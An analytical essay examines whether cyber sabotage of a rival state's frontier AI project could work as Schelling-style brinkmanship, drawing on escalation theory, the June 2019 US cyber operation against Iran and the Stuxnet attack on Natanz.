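# Cyber operations as instruments of brinkmanship in AI rivalry

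## Brinkmanship and cyber operations explained

Brinkmanship is the practice of coercing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster until one side gives way. The theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other but neither could expect to survive the attempt. Cyber operations are intrusions into another party's computers and networks to spy on or damage them. States carry them out all the time, mostly in secret. Since 2025 several strategists have proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects, by cyberattack among other means, a scheme known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Such a threat might work as brinkmanship, or the sabotage might stay within what the political scientist Joshua Rovner calls an intelligence contest, a struggle to collect, exploit and deny information.

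### The threat that leaves something to chance

The word "brinkmanship" was already in use when the economist Thomas Schelling adopted it, as the blog Arms Control Wonk notes in *Thomas Schelling* (2017), but the theory is his. He set it out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) and developed it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). It starts from the difficulty of making a nuclear threat believable. A state that carries out such a threat against a nuclear-armed rival also brings ruin on itself. The rival knows this and can expect that, when the moment comes, the state will prefer not to act.

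Schelling's solution is to threaten a risk of disaster. He illustrates this with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, she can ignore him. If he starts rocking the boat, she has a reason to row, because it may now tip over whether he wants it to or not. He only has to choose a small chance of drowning, which someone with enough at stake might well do. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance, and the key is that the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control".

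Schelling traced the element of chance in a nuclear crisis to false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, and the ordinary workings of government. A hurried decision can depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff has finished, and who holds delegated authority, so two cautious governments can stumble into a war that neither chose. On this account, a limited war coerces partly by raising the odds of a general one, which is why troops too few to win may still deter. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, with two climbers roped together on it, neither able to tell how dangerous the next step is.

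Ambiguity alone is not brinkmanship. A government that says it may or may not retaliate still controls that decision, and its rival will guess that it would prefer not to retaliate.

Schelling also distinguished threats meant to keep a rival from starting something from threats meant to make it stop. He called the second kind "compellent", and a threat demanding that a rival halt an AI project already under way would be an example. The threatener usually has to start inflicting harm before the target complies. Schelling's example is a driver who, when a hitchhiker pulls a gun on him, drives dangerously fast until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Both may die in the first few seconds, before the hitchhiker has understood the demand, so the driver can only go at a speed whose danger he can tolerate for that long.

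### How much risk is enough

An example with invented numbers shows how narrow the useful range can be. One state, the builder, gains 10 by finishing a project. Its rival loses 50 if the builder finishes. Each state loses 1,000 if they go to war.

If the builder carries on under a probability *p* of war, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*. Stopping is worth nothing, so carrying on is better only if *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. The rival compares a certain loss of 50 with an expected loss of 1,000*p*, so it will accept a risk of up to 5 percent to make the builder stop. The threat therefore works only when the risk is between about 1 and 5 percent. The builder carries on if the risk is lower, and if it is higher, the rival would rather live with the finished project, so a builder who knows this has little reason to believe the threat.

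Schelling derives the same limits in general form. The floor is 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the target's loss from disaster divided by its gain from defiance; here *X* is 100. The ceiling is 1/(*a*(1 + *Y*)), where *Y* is the threatener's loss from disaster on the corresponding scale. In the example *Y* is 19 (a further loss of 950 divided by the 50 that stopping the project would save). The factor *a* is the share of the threatened risk that the threatener runs even if the target complies. The example sets it at 1, the worst case. A target that can comply quickly lowers *a* and so raises the ceiling. In Schelling's analysis, the best threat carries a risk just above the floor.

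Small changes to the numbers can close the gap altogether:

- If finishing is worth 60 to the builder, it will tolerate a risk of 5.7 percent, more than the rival will run, and no level of risk works.
- If there is an even chance that the builder fails to notice the danger and carries on regardless, the rival's ceiling drops to about 2.6 percent. If the builder is certain not to notice, the ceiling is zero.

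Nobody in a real crisis has figures like these, which Schelling acknowledged by making the slope irregular. When neither side can measure the risk, a workable band four percentage points wide is hard to hit.

### Rival accounts of the chance

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's argument into formal game theory. In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (1990, online 2009), states compete by taking steps that raise the risk of a crisis running out of control, until one of them finds the risk too high and withdraws. Powell calls this risk "autonomous" because it comes from the steps themselves, and no leader decides to bring the disaster about. The builder and its rival in the example knew each other's stakes, but in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) neither state is sure how resolved the other is. Under that uncertainty, the more resolved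 state may lose, and a state may even become less likely to prevail as its resolve grows.

Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that this account leaves out the person who decides. An accident can make a crisis worse, but someone still has to choose to respond with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a confused American U-2 pilot flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Leaders on both sides could still choose how to respond. Pauly and McDermott therefore replace the slope with a series of ledges, where a climber who falls can still decide whether to climb back up.

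Pauly and McDermott trace the element of chance in brinkmanship to three sources, which can overlap: accidents, leaders who lose control of themselves through panic, anger or misreading, and leaders who lose control of others, such as a subordinate with authority to fire. Powell had argued in 1985 that if leaders stay rational and in command, limited strikes stay limited and nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can still make the decision themselves and be unpredictable, because neither the leaders nor their opponents know what the leaders will do when humiliated or afraid.

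Faking irrationality seems to be hard. In 1969 President Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace and told Henry Kissinger to let the Soviet ambassador know that the president was out of control. Nixon hoped to frighten the North Vietnamese into a settlement, but they thought he was calculating and playing a part.

The psychological account fits these episodes well, though Pauly and McDermott offer it as a theory with illustrations and warn that it may not apply outside nuclear crises. A policy roundtable of the Robert Jervis International Security Studies Forum (RJISSF) points out that Schelling's strategy, from which both accounts start, rests on the assumption that inadvertent war is a strong possibility. The disagreement matters in practice for sabotage, because someone persuaded by Powell would look for an operation that carries a risk of its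 own, while someone persuaded by Pauly and McDermott would ask which leader the operation might enrage or mislead.

Later work also considers the direct effect of the force a state uses, which pure brinkmanship ignores. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) models a trade-off in which using more power also raises the risk. The more likely the defender is to have greater resolve, the less power the challenger uses. *Threading the Needle* (2025) departs further from Schelling and argues that limited conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent when they can both succeed militarily and stay within the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. Kenkel and Schram (2024) distinguish "contests of nerves" from "contests of capabilities" and find that more resolved states may choose less risky measures in the latter.

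Sabotage could easily be classed as a capability rather than as brinkmanship, because a saboteur who sets a rival's project back six months gains that time even if neither side ever fears a war.

### Access, effect and attribution

A cyber operation begins with gaining access to the target's network. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) stress that this takes a lot of time and preparation, especially against important systems, which often run customised software and are not connected to the Internet. States that want the option of attacking in a crisis therefore gain access beforehand and maintain it, a practice called pre-positioning.

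Once inside a system, an intruder can copy or alter data, disable the system, or in rare cases break machinery. Unlike a bomb, which will damage almost any building, malicious code may work on one configuration and do nothing to another. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide, almost all running versions of a single older Windows system. Intruders also lose access as defenders update their software. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely last six months, compared with five to fifteen years for a guided bomb.

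Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation, and with what confidence. A victim may take months to identify the attacker, or may know quickly and prefer to say nothing. Coercion is less effective if the target cannot tell whose demand to meet, although an attacker can always identify itself in private.

Spying and attack need the same access. According to Chris Inglis, a former senior American official cited by Borghard and Lonergan, planners at US Cyber Command in 2009 and 2010 judged the first 90 percent of reconnaissance, defence and attack to be the same work of finding and fixing a target. A defender who discovers an intruder therefore learns that somebody can get in, but little about what they intend.

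A foothold is also awkward to use as a threat, because proving that it exists helps the defender close it, sometimes within minutes. Schelling made the general point in 1960 that evidence a weapon works may be just what the enemy needs to prepare against it. Unlike a missile, a foothold often becomes useless once it is revealed.

### Forms of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity of a conflict, or a change in its kind, that at least one side regards as crossing an important threshold. The sides may disagree about where that threshold lies.

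Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a rival's threshold to win or to show resolve. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the act to cross that threshold, as when it intrudes only to look around in a network that the rival considers vital. (Schelling's "inadvertent war" is broader and includes accidents and false alarms.) Escalation is cross-domain when a state responds to an act in one domain with an act in another, such as answering a cyberattack with an air strike. This can be deliberate or part of a spiral that nobody planned.

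The record up to 2019 mostly supports Borghard and Lonergan, who doubt the view of many officials and scholars that cyber operations escalate easily. They cite a survey by Brandon Valeriano and colleagues of incidents between 2000 and 2014, in which most exchanges that escalated stayed at low severity, usually within one step of the original incident. They found two cases of states answering cyber operations with military force, an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas operatives in 2019. Neither target was a state able to hit back hard. Borghard and Lonergan argue that escalation is rare because cyber weapons are often unavailable in a crisis and their effects are too uncertain and limited to provoke much of a response. That may not carry over to AI, because the incidents in the survey had modest stakes, and a government that believed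 its rival was close to lasting dominance would face much higher ones.

### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, which aims to build the most capable models of its day, needs tens of thousands or more specialised chips, installed in data centres that use a lot of power. It also needs training data and a fairly small number of researchers and engineers who know how to make the rest work. The training run is a long computation, on many chips, that produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that can be stored in computer files.

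Cyber operations against a rival's AI program differ in their effects. Stealing a model's weights narrows the leader's advantage without slowing its work, because the leader keeps its own copy. Interrupting a training run delays it, but engineers save their progress at intervals and can usually resume from the last good copy. Destroying chips or power equipment causes a much longer delay, because they have to be replaced. Subtly corrupting the data or the computation might do the most harm and attract the least attention, since the owner could mistake it for an ordinary engineering failure.

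The builder's project in the worked example had a definite end. Real projects produce one model after another, and it is unclear when a rival would count its 50 as lost. Sabotaging such a project mostly delays it, so a saboteur who wanted to stop it would need to repeat the sabotage or make the owner afraid of what comes next.

### Three tests

Fear of that kind is where brinkmanship would come in. Three questions decide whether a cyber operation could produce it.

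1. Do both sides bear the risk? Damage to the target's data centre is a cost to the target alone. The operation has to raise the chance of something that would hurt the attacker too, such as a war, or code that spreads back into the attacker's own economy.
2. Is the risk beyond the control of the side that created it? An attacker who can stop at any moment, and whose victim will predictably absorb the damage, is making an ordinary threat to inflict more of the same.
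3. Does the target perceive the risk before it decides? In the worked example a danger that the builder never notices is worth nothing to the rival, at any probability. An owner who blames a failed training run on faulty hardware has suffered a loss and received no threat.

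## Cyberattack in place of a military strike: the United States and Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off at the last minute. On the same day, US Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian military computers. Scholars often cite the episode as a crisis in which a cyberattack replaced an air strike and let both sides step back. If they are right, a cyber operation can lower the shared risk of war. That makes it an odd instrument for brinkmanship, which depends on raising that risk.

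### What happened, and who says so

Six tankers had been attacked in the Gulf of Oman in May and June, apparently with limpet mines, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Cyberattack Degraded Iran's Ability to Target Shipping*. Washington blamed Iran, which denied it. DW reported that Washington then said the drone had been in international airspace, while Tehran said it had been in Iranian airspace.

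Just Security's *Reassessing U.S. Cyber Operations Against Iran and the Use of Force* recounts that the air strikes would have hit missile and radar sites. Trump said he stopped them when he learned that 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone, and he promised new sanctions instead. The cyber operation went ahead, and Barnes and Gibbons-Neff (2019) reported in the *New York Times* that the administration allowed it because its planners intended it to stay below the threshold of armed conflict.

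Accounts of the target changed over the summer. Yahoo News, which broke the story, described an attack on "an Iranian spy group", as Lawfare noted. Nakashima (2019), in *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran*, then reported that it had disabled computers controlling rocket and missile launches. Three officials told the Associated Press the same, in a report carried by Truthdig as *After Drone Shootdown, U.S. Struck Iranian Computers*. In late August officials gave a narrower account, saying the operation had wiped out a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard, its elite paramilitary force, used to pick out tankers. *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakashima and Sonne, 2019) also reported this. The lawyer Robert Chesney (2019), in *A Cyber Command Operational Update*, points out that the officials now called the reports of missile systems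 inaccurate, which he took as a warning to outsiders not to believe such accounts too readily. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker entry, *Attack on Iranian computer systems* (2019), still gives missile systems as the target.

No American official confirmed the operation on the record at the time. The Pentagon declined to discuss it, and MIT Technology Review's *The US has launched a cyber attack against Iran's weapons systems* (2019) quotes Vice President Pence telling CBS, "We never comment on covert operations." The officials who spoke anonymously had a reason to make the operation look good. Julian Barnes of the *New York Times* explained in an NPR interview, published by WKMS as *'New York Times' Report* (2019), that they spoke because colleagues had doubts about it. Some of those colleagues thought the attack had revealed too much about American capabilities, and some may have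 preferred the air strikes.

Iran publicly denied that any cyberattack had worked. Its communications minister tweeted that Iran had faced 33 million cyberattacks in the previous year and that none had succeeded. Radio Farda found no other official response. According to Crisis Group, the minister said on 24 June that the Americans "try hard" but had not yet carried out a successful attack.

Two months later, officials told Barnes that Iran had increased its cyber activity in recent months but had not escalated further since 20 June. He added that much of this conflict is covert and that outsiders cannot be sure what is happening. Iran had seized a British tanker in the meantime, so the operation had not ended Iran's open attacks on shipping. Any calm after the June crisis ended in January 2020, when the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and Iran fired missiles at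 bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

The cancelled strike is well established, because Trump announced it himself. A cyber operation very likely took place, since several news organisations reported it, citing different officials. The claim that Iran reacted mildly is weaker, because it comes from the attacker's own officials and covers only about ten weeks.

### Why cyber operations might rarely escalate

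In autumn 2019, Borghard and Lonergan published their argument that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. They were responding to a common fear. In 2017, American intelligence and military leaders had told Congress that countries with offensive cyber capabilities might strike first in a crisis and escalate quickly. Borghard and Lonergan asked why this had not happened yet and gave four reasons.

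First, a state may have nothing suitable to use when it wants to hit back, because gaining access takes longer than a crisis allows. The shortage gets worse as a confrontation goes on. Defenders learn something from each attack about how the attacker got in and close that route, so both sides use up their options until they have to stop and rebuild. Borghard and Lonergan think these pauses help because they give leaders time to consider alternatives, let tempers at home cool, and allow the two governments to explain themselves to each other.

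A rich state could get round this by pre-positioning, which means gaining access before a crisis. The Russian malware reported in American infrastructure in 2018 suggests that some states try. Borghard and Lonergan reply that defenders may find such footholds before the crisis starts, and that footholds adequate for an opening attack are hard to keep through several rounds. In June 2019 the United States needed only one round, and it had spent weeks preparing for it. The argument also assumes that gaining access takes a lot of skilled work, so anything that makes the work much faster weakens this first reason more than the other three.

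Their second reason is that the effects are uncertain and usually limited. They consider the worst case people tend to worry about, an attack on a power grid. In 2015 attackers whom investigators linked to Russia cut off electricity to 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Power came back within hours, although the companies ran at reduced capacity for some time, and nobody is known to have died. Their example of a larger blackout is Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, many of them for weeks. The storm killed 159 people in the United States, directly or indirectly, about 50 of them because of the long power cuts. That toll is serious, but a modest conventional attack could easily exceed it. They knew of no reported death caused directly by a cyber operation in more than thirty years of recorded operations up to 2019.

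Cyber operations can still do great financial damage. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost companies an estimated $10 billion, though no government treated it as an act of war. Borghard and Lonergan also concede that rivals may judge harm differently, so an operation that one government considers minor may cross a vital threshold for another. They propose better communication, and cite a 2013 agreement that allowed the United States and Russia to discuss cyber incidents through a channel built for nuclear risks. Such differences in judgment matter for AI because the owner of a training run might regard its destruction as a disaster, even though it would probably kill nobody.

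The third reason is that an operation that causes visible damage exposes the access and tools behind it, which may not work again. Preparing the intelligence for an operation may take a hundred times the effort of carrying it out. Borghard and Lonergan accept that when the stakes are high, leaders may want to use a foothold before they lose it, but point out that using the capability almost guarantees losing it. An attack can also end a valuable source of intelligence, since the same foothold may be supplying secrets every day. The victim has reason to wait too, because it needs time to establish who attacked it and to decide how much evidence it can safely publish.

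The Iranian operation involved this trade-off. According to Chesney, the officials who spoke to the *Times* in August were partly trying to quell internal doubts about whether the attack had been worth the lost intelligence and access. He doubts that the loss was total, since Cyber Command may well have had other ways in. The officials were also surprised by how long the damage had lasted.

Fourth, Borghard and Lonergan think a state that cannot answer a cyberattack in kind will seldom want to respond with military force. Cyber operations have not produced the violence that makes a public demand revenge, so leaders face less pressure to order a strike.

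They present all this as hypotheses, and say that technical features alone cannot explain a government's decisions. The argument is still persuasive for ordinary times because the four reasons support one another. A state that has only a few weak options, and gives something up by revealing any of them, will usually either not retaliate or respond with something similar. But the fourth reason depends heavily on the second, because an operation that did enough damage would also end the reluctance to use force.

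### What the record can and cannot support

Their main evidence is a survey by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which states mostly answered minor incidents with minor incidents. The number of incidents rose over the period, but Valeriano and his colleagues attribute the increase to spying and disruption, with no matching growth in seriously damaging attacks. Using later data from the same research programme, Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* (2019) counts 20 cyber conflicts between the United States and Iran from 2000 to 2016, of which Iran started 13 and the United States seven.

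The two known military responses to hackers, against the Islamic State and Hamas, also fit the argument, since the force was limited and neither wider conflict grew. Borghard and Lonergan add that in 2018 Cyber Command took a Russian "troll farm", the Internet Research Agency, offline around the midterm elections without starting a cycle of escalation. They call this early and limited evidence.

There are two problems with inferring from such a record that cyber operations are safe. First, governments choose which operations to launch and presumably avoid those they expect to start a war, so the record is a selected sample of the operations they considered. It can show that states have used cyber operations cautiously, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if one of them stopped being cautious. Second, a public dataset includes only incidents that became public. If a state answered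 a secret intrusion with a secret act of its own, researchers could easily miss the connection.

Borghard and Lonergan see the greatest danger of escalation when the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate. If that side cannot escalate by cyber means, for any of the reasons they list, it may turn to military force, and the two sides could end up in a war that neither wants. They expect such cases to be rare, since a single cyber incident is unlikely to do enough damage to start this sequence.

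In the exception, their first reason has the opposite effect. A shortage of cyber options ordinarily makes a government pause, but if the government is determined to act, the shortage leaves it with air strikes. A state would be in this position if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI and it had found no way into the rival's data centres.

### The cyberattack as a conciliatory signal

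Valeriano and Jensen (2019) went further than the claim that cyber operations do little harm. In *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, published five days after the drone went down, they argued that such operations can help by giving a leader an alternative to bombing. They wrote that the debate over how to respond had offered a false choice between killing people and backing down, and that the cyberattack was a third option. They described two operations, one of them apparently aimed at disabling missile sites, though officials later denied that part of the story. In November, Jensen and Valeriano made the point more generally in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), writing that cyber operations had tended to offer great powers "escalatory offramps".

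Lonergan and Lonergan (2022) give the fullest version of this idea in *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises*. They are the same two scholars cited earlier; Erica Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan. Their book, *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (2023), combines this work with their earlier theory of escalation. Erica Lonergan also explains the idea in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, written in early 2024.

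An accommodative signal, as she uses the term, combines resolve with reassurance. The sender acts forcefully enough to show that it will protect its interests, but with enough restraint to leave the other side room to stop. A cyberattack can do both. It is a real act against the opponent's government, so a president can say that he responded. But it does not kill anyone directly, and it does far less damage to the target than an air strike would. It is also hard for the public to see, and the sender can deny it, so the target's leaders can accept the damage without looking weak at home. This removes one of their reasons to retaliate.

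The June crisis fits this description fairly well. American officials never publicly claimed the attack, but they described it anonymously to reporters, and some said it let the United States "demonstrate strength". Lonergan thinks these anonymous accounts were probably meant to make sure Iran got the message. Iran denied that any attack had succeeded, as one would expect from a government that preferred to let the matter drop, but also from one that was embarrassed by the loss of a database or was planning its reply in private.

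Deniability reassures because few people know what happened, but an attack works as a signal only if the target knows about it and can guess who did it and why. The leaks solved that problem in 2019. In another case, an attacker trying to be noticed might reveal too much for the target's leaders to ignore.

Lonergan says this does not make cyberattacks good at coercion. They have trouble doing enough harm to deter or compel anyone, and revealing a capability to make a threat may ruin it. She argues that cyberattacks are useful for calming a crisis partly because of these weaknesses. In *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, Lonergan (2022) extends the point to the first weeks of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, when cyberattacks had played a small part. She finds little evidence that cyber operations coerce states or lead to military conflict.

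The article led to an exchange in the journal *Security Studies*. Fiona Cunningham replied with *Accommodative Signaling in Cyberspace and the Role of Risk* (2022), and *Cyber Operations and Signaling* (2022) was the authors' response. The amount of risk in a signal is central to brinkmanship. The kind of threat Schelling described works by making the target fear disaster, while a conciliatory cyberattack depends on the target believing that no disaster will follow. The same operation could in principle partly convey both messages, but the more it reassures Iran that nothing worse is coming, the less reason Iran has to be afraid.

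### Why a crisis may be different

Michael Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, argues that policymakers should not count on any of this. He accepts that cyber operations have not led to war in day-to-day competition between states, but he objects to applying that finding to a crisis, by which he means a confrontation where important interests are at stake, war has become more likely, and leaders feel they have little time.

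Fischerkeller's best evidence comes from Valeriano, Jensen and Maness's dataset of cyber disputes, which is the basis for the optimistic claim. Earlier scholars had learned that ordinary disputes are a poor guide to crises, because only 23 percent of the militarised disputes in a standard dataset included one. Fischerkeller looked for crises among the cyber disputes and found none. The data can therefore show that low-level hacking stays at a low level, but not what happens when a state hacks its rival with war in prospect. He also notes that no two nuclear-armed peers had ever used cyber operations against each other in a militarised crisis. Iran was neither a peer of the United States nor a nuclear power, so June 2019 was not such a case.

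Without direct evidence, Fischerkeller reasons from older theories of crisis behaviour. States share few understandings about which cyber operations are acceptable in a crisis, which makes inadvertent escalation more likely. An operation's effects may also go beyond what the attacking state ordered. The target system may be too complex for anyone to predict how it will fail, and malicious code may spread along a network that serves both soldiers and civilians. Physical damage in one place may also set off failures elsewhere, as when a small local grid is connected to a much larger one. The victim might accept in quiet times that the excess damage was an accident, but it will be more suspicious in a crisis.

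Fischerkeller is especially doubtful about reversible attacks, which a state can undo if its opponent backs down. Herbert Lin and Max Smeets had argued that a target has more reason to comply if it knows it can get its systems back. Fischerkeller disagrees, drawing on Schelling's argument that the advantage in a crisis often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. An attacker that can undo its own attack has kept that chance for itself. The opponent may take this as a sign of weak commitment and push harder. He thinks this is a particular danger in a confrontation over Taiwan, because many in China believe the United States is in decline.

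This last argument is less convincing than the one about the data. It assumes that the attacker mainly wants to win the crisis. In June 2019 the United States seems to have wanted to punish Iran, protect shipping and avoid a war, none of which required leaving Iran facing disaster. Fischerkeller's reasoning applies better to a state making a demand that its opponent badly wants to refuse, such as a demand to halt an AI project.

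The disagreement has narrowed since 2019. In *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (Gambrill and Schroeder, 2022), Fischerkeller says that the assumption of non-escalation holds up in day-to-day competition. Lonergan says there is "emerging evidence" that cyber operations could help end crises, because they lack physical violence and leave room for doubt about who was responsible. Katherine Hasty, another contributor, adds that easy access to mild options may keep the United States in a higher level of conflict with a rival such as China than it would otherwise have.

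Both accounts make cyberattacks hard to use for brinkmanship. If Lonergan is right, the operation carries too little danger to frighten anyone. If Fischerkeller is right about unpredictable effects, it does carry danger, of the kind Powell called autonomous, but the attacker would have no good way to judge how much it had created and so to keep it within the narrow range where a threat works.

### Whether one crisis can show substitution

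People often conflate two claims in the case for substitution. The first is that the cyber option helped Trump call off the air strike, and the second is that the cyberattack calmed Iran.

The first needs a comparison with a president who had no cyber option, and there are good reasons to think Trump might have cancelled the strike without one. His stated reason was the number of people who would die, which would have been the same whether or not he had a cyber option. The cyber operation had also been planned before that evening. Nakashima reported that it had been in the works for weeks, if not months, and that the Pentagon had proposed it after the attacks on two tankers in June. Defence officials told the Associated Press that it was a contingency plan. It might have gone ahead alongside the air strike, or in response to the tanker attacks even if Iran had not shot down the drone.

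Some evidence does suggest substitution. The *Times* reported that officials let the operation proceed because it stayed below the threshold of armed conflict, which suggests that they compared the likely consequences of both responses and kept the safer one. Trump may also have found it easier to call off the strike because the cyberattack was already under way. This would be a weaker form of substitution, in which the cyberattack was one consideration among several.

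Trump's cancellation of the strike is only weak evidence that the cyber option influenced him, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the cyber option made no difference, leaving a 50 percent chance that Trump would cancel, and that it raised that chance to 90 percent. Learning that he cancelled should raise the observer's confidence that the option mattered from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 percent. If the prospect of 150 deaths alone would have given an 80 percent chance of cancelling, that confidence should rise to only 53 percent. Several similar crises, some with a cyber option and some without, would provide much stronger evidence.

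The claim about Iran is harder to test, partly because it is unclear what the cyberattack should be compared with. It was less provocative than an air strike killing 150 people would have been, but Trump had already called the strike off. Compared with doing nothing, wiping a military database was a small provocation. The attack could have calmed the crisis by restraining Washington, which is the first claim again, or by convincing Iran that further attacks would have consequences. The second is possible, but Iran received several signals at once. Trump had also said publicly that he stopped a strike with minutes to spare, implied that he might still order one, and announced sanctions. Nobody outside the Iranian leadership can say which of these signals, if any, influenced Iran.

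In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, Chesney calls the operation "what proved to be a de-escalatory response". The evidence shows only that the United States attacked an Iranian military network during a crisis and that the crisis did not get worse over the following weeks. This is still evidence against the view that a cyberattack in a tense moment is bound to start a war. The operation is a poor precedent for brinkmanship, because the United States attached no known demand to it and seems to have chosen it for its low risk.

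### When cyberattacks accompany open force

In January 2024, militants backed by Iran killed three American service members in a drone attack. This time the United States responded with several days of military strikes on Iranian targets and Iran's proxies in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. According to the *New York Times*, two officials said it had also carried out cyber operations against Iranian targets but gave no details.

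Writing about the 2024 crisis for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Lonergan calls June 2019 an "imperfect" analogy. The United States launched a cyberattack without an air strike in 2019, but in 2024 it also carried out many air strikes. She thinks the difference probably reflects the higher stakes in 2024, when Americans had died. She still sees a conciliatory element in the combination. The United States bombed Iran's interests abroad but seems to have confined its attack on Iran itself to cyberspace, where Iran's leaders could more easily leave it unanswered.

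That reading is plausible, but it changes the theory. A cyberattack now helps decide where force is used instead of replacing it. The reading is also hard to disprove, because it treats a cyberattack as restraint whether the United States bombs nothing or bombs somewhere else. Testing it would require knowing whether the United States had seriously considered striking Iranian territory, and whether the cyber option was a reason it didn't.

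American officials also hinted to NBC News beforehand that cyber operations would be part of the response. Lonergan believes this was probably the first known time the United States warned of a cyberattack before carrying it out. The officials named no target or method, since either could have helped Iran protect itself. A government can apparently threaten a cyberattack if it keeps the threat vague, but the target then does not know how much it stands to lose.

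The open fighting between the United States and Iran in 2025 and 2026 differs even more from the pattern of June 2019. A cyber operation carried out alongside an air campaign is not evidence that hacking can replace bombing, and if the other side escalates, its reaction to the hacking is almost impossible to separate from its reaction to the bombs. The fighting does limit how far anyone can generalise from the 2019 crisis. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, part of the same programme that the Stuxnet malware had damaged some fifteen years before. Cyber sabotage may have delayed a government's decision to use force against that programme, but it did not prevent it.

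## Sabotage as part of an intelligence contest: Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious code that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in the years up to 2010. It is the closest precedent for secretly sabotaging a rival's strategic technology, and some proposals for sabotaging AI projects take it as a model. Unlike the American attack of June 2019, it went on for years, and its makers wanted the Iranians to blame their own engineers. A state that hides its sabotage this carefully is not making a threat, so the operation looks more like a move in what Rovner calls an intelligence contest than like brinkmanship. Stuxnet did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, and Iranian nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025.

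### Damage meant to look like bad engineering

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the heavier atoms from the lighter ones that a reactor or a bomb needs. Iran said it was enriching uranium for peaceful purposes. The United States and Israel suspected that Iran wanted a weapon, and most accounts attribute Stuxnet to them, though neither government has officially admitted making it.

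The best-known account of the American and Israeli role comes from the journalist David Sanger, who interviewed American, Israeli and European officials and published his findings in June 2012. The German-language article *Olympische Spiele*, named after the operation's codename, Olympic Games, quotes his account. According to a passage in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Will Stuxnet Start Another Arms Race*, Washington worked so closely with Israel because an Israeli military unit had the technical skill and detailed intelligence about Natanz, and because American officials wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing the plant.

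While centrifuges broke, the plant's instruments showed nothing wrong. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier on Security, 2013) includes an estimate that more than half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. In *To kill a centrifuge*, Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, distinguishes an early, very quiet form of the attack from a later one that was more likely to be discovered. He thinks the attackers could have wrecked many machines at once but preferred to wear them out slowly. Sanger reported that the unexplained failures led to recriminations, the shutdown of whole blocks of centrifuges, and the firing of scientists.

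The malware stayed hidden for about three years, according to 2021 press reports reposted on the blog Law in Action. In mid-2010 it turned up on computers far from Natanz, and private security researchers began to analyze it. President Obama decided to continue the operation anyway, and two newer versions hit the plant in the following weeks. That November, President Ahmadinejad acknowledged that "enemies" had sabotaged centrifuges with malicious code, according to press coverage quoted in the online essay *Stuxnet*.

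Iran did not retaliate seriously at first. RealClearWorld's *The Risks of Covert Warfare Between Israel & Iran* (2011) suggests that its leaders may have suspected a trap, in which retaliating would give the other side a pretext for war. In 2012 an attack that many blamed on Iran disabled thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and some analysts saw it as delayed retaliation. Even if they are right, Iran limited its response to sabotage of a less protected target.

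Iran may also have held back because it went a long time without knowing it had been attacked, and by the time it knew, its enrichment was recovering. Or it may have lacked a good way to retaliate. These explanations have different implications for other rivalries. If Iran held back because it feared a war with a much stronger country, a state that sabotaged a rival of equal strength could not count on the same restraint.

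### How much time it bought

Sanger reported that the last of the attacks, a few weeks after the malware was discovered, temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's programme, also put the number at about 1,000 but dated the losses to late 2009 or early 2010. Because the dates differ by about half a year, the two accounts may not describe the same machines.

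Estimates of the delay differ more. Sanger reported that the Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Langner also put the delay at about two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the attack may have slowed the programme's expansion for a while but did not set it back, and that it made Iran more careful about protecting its plants.

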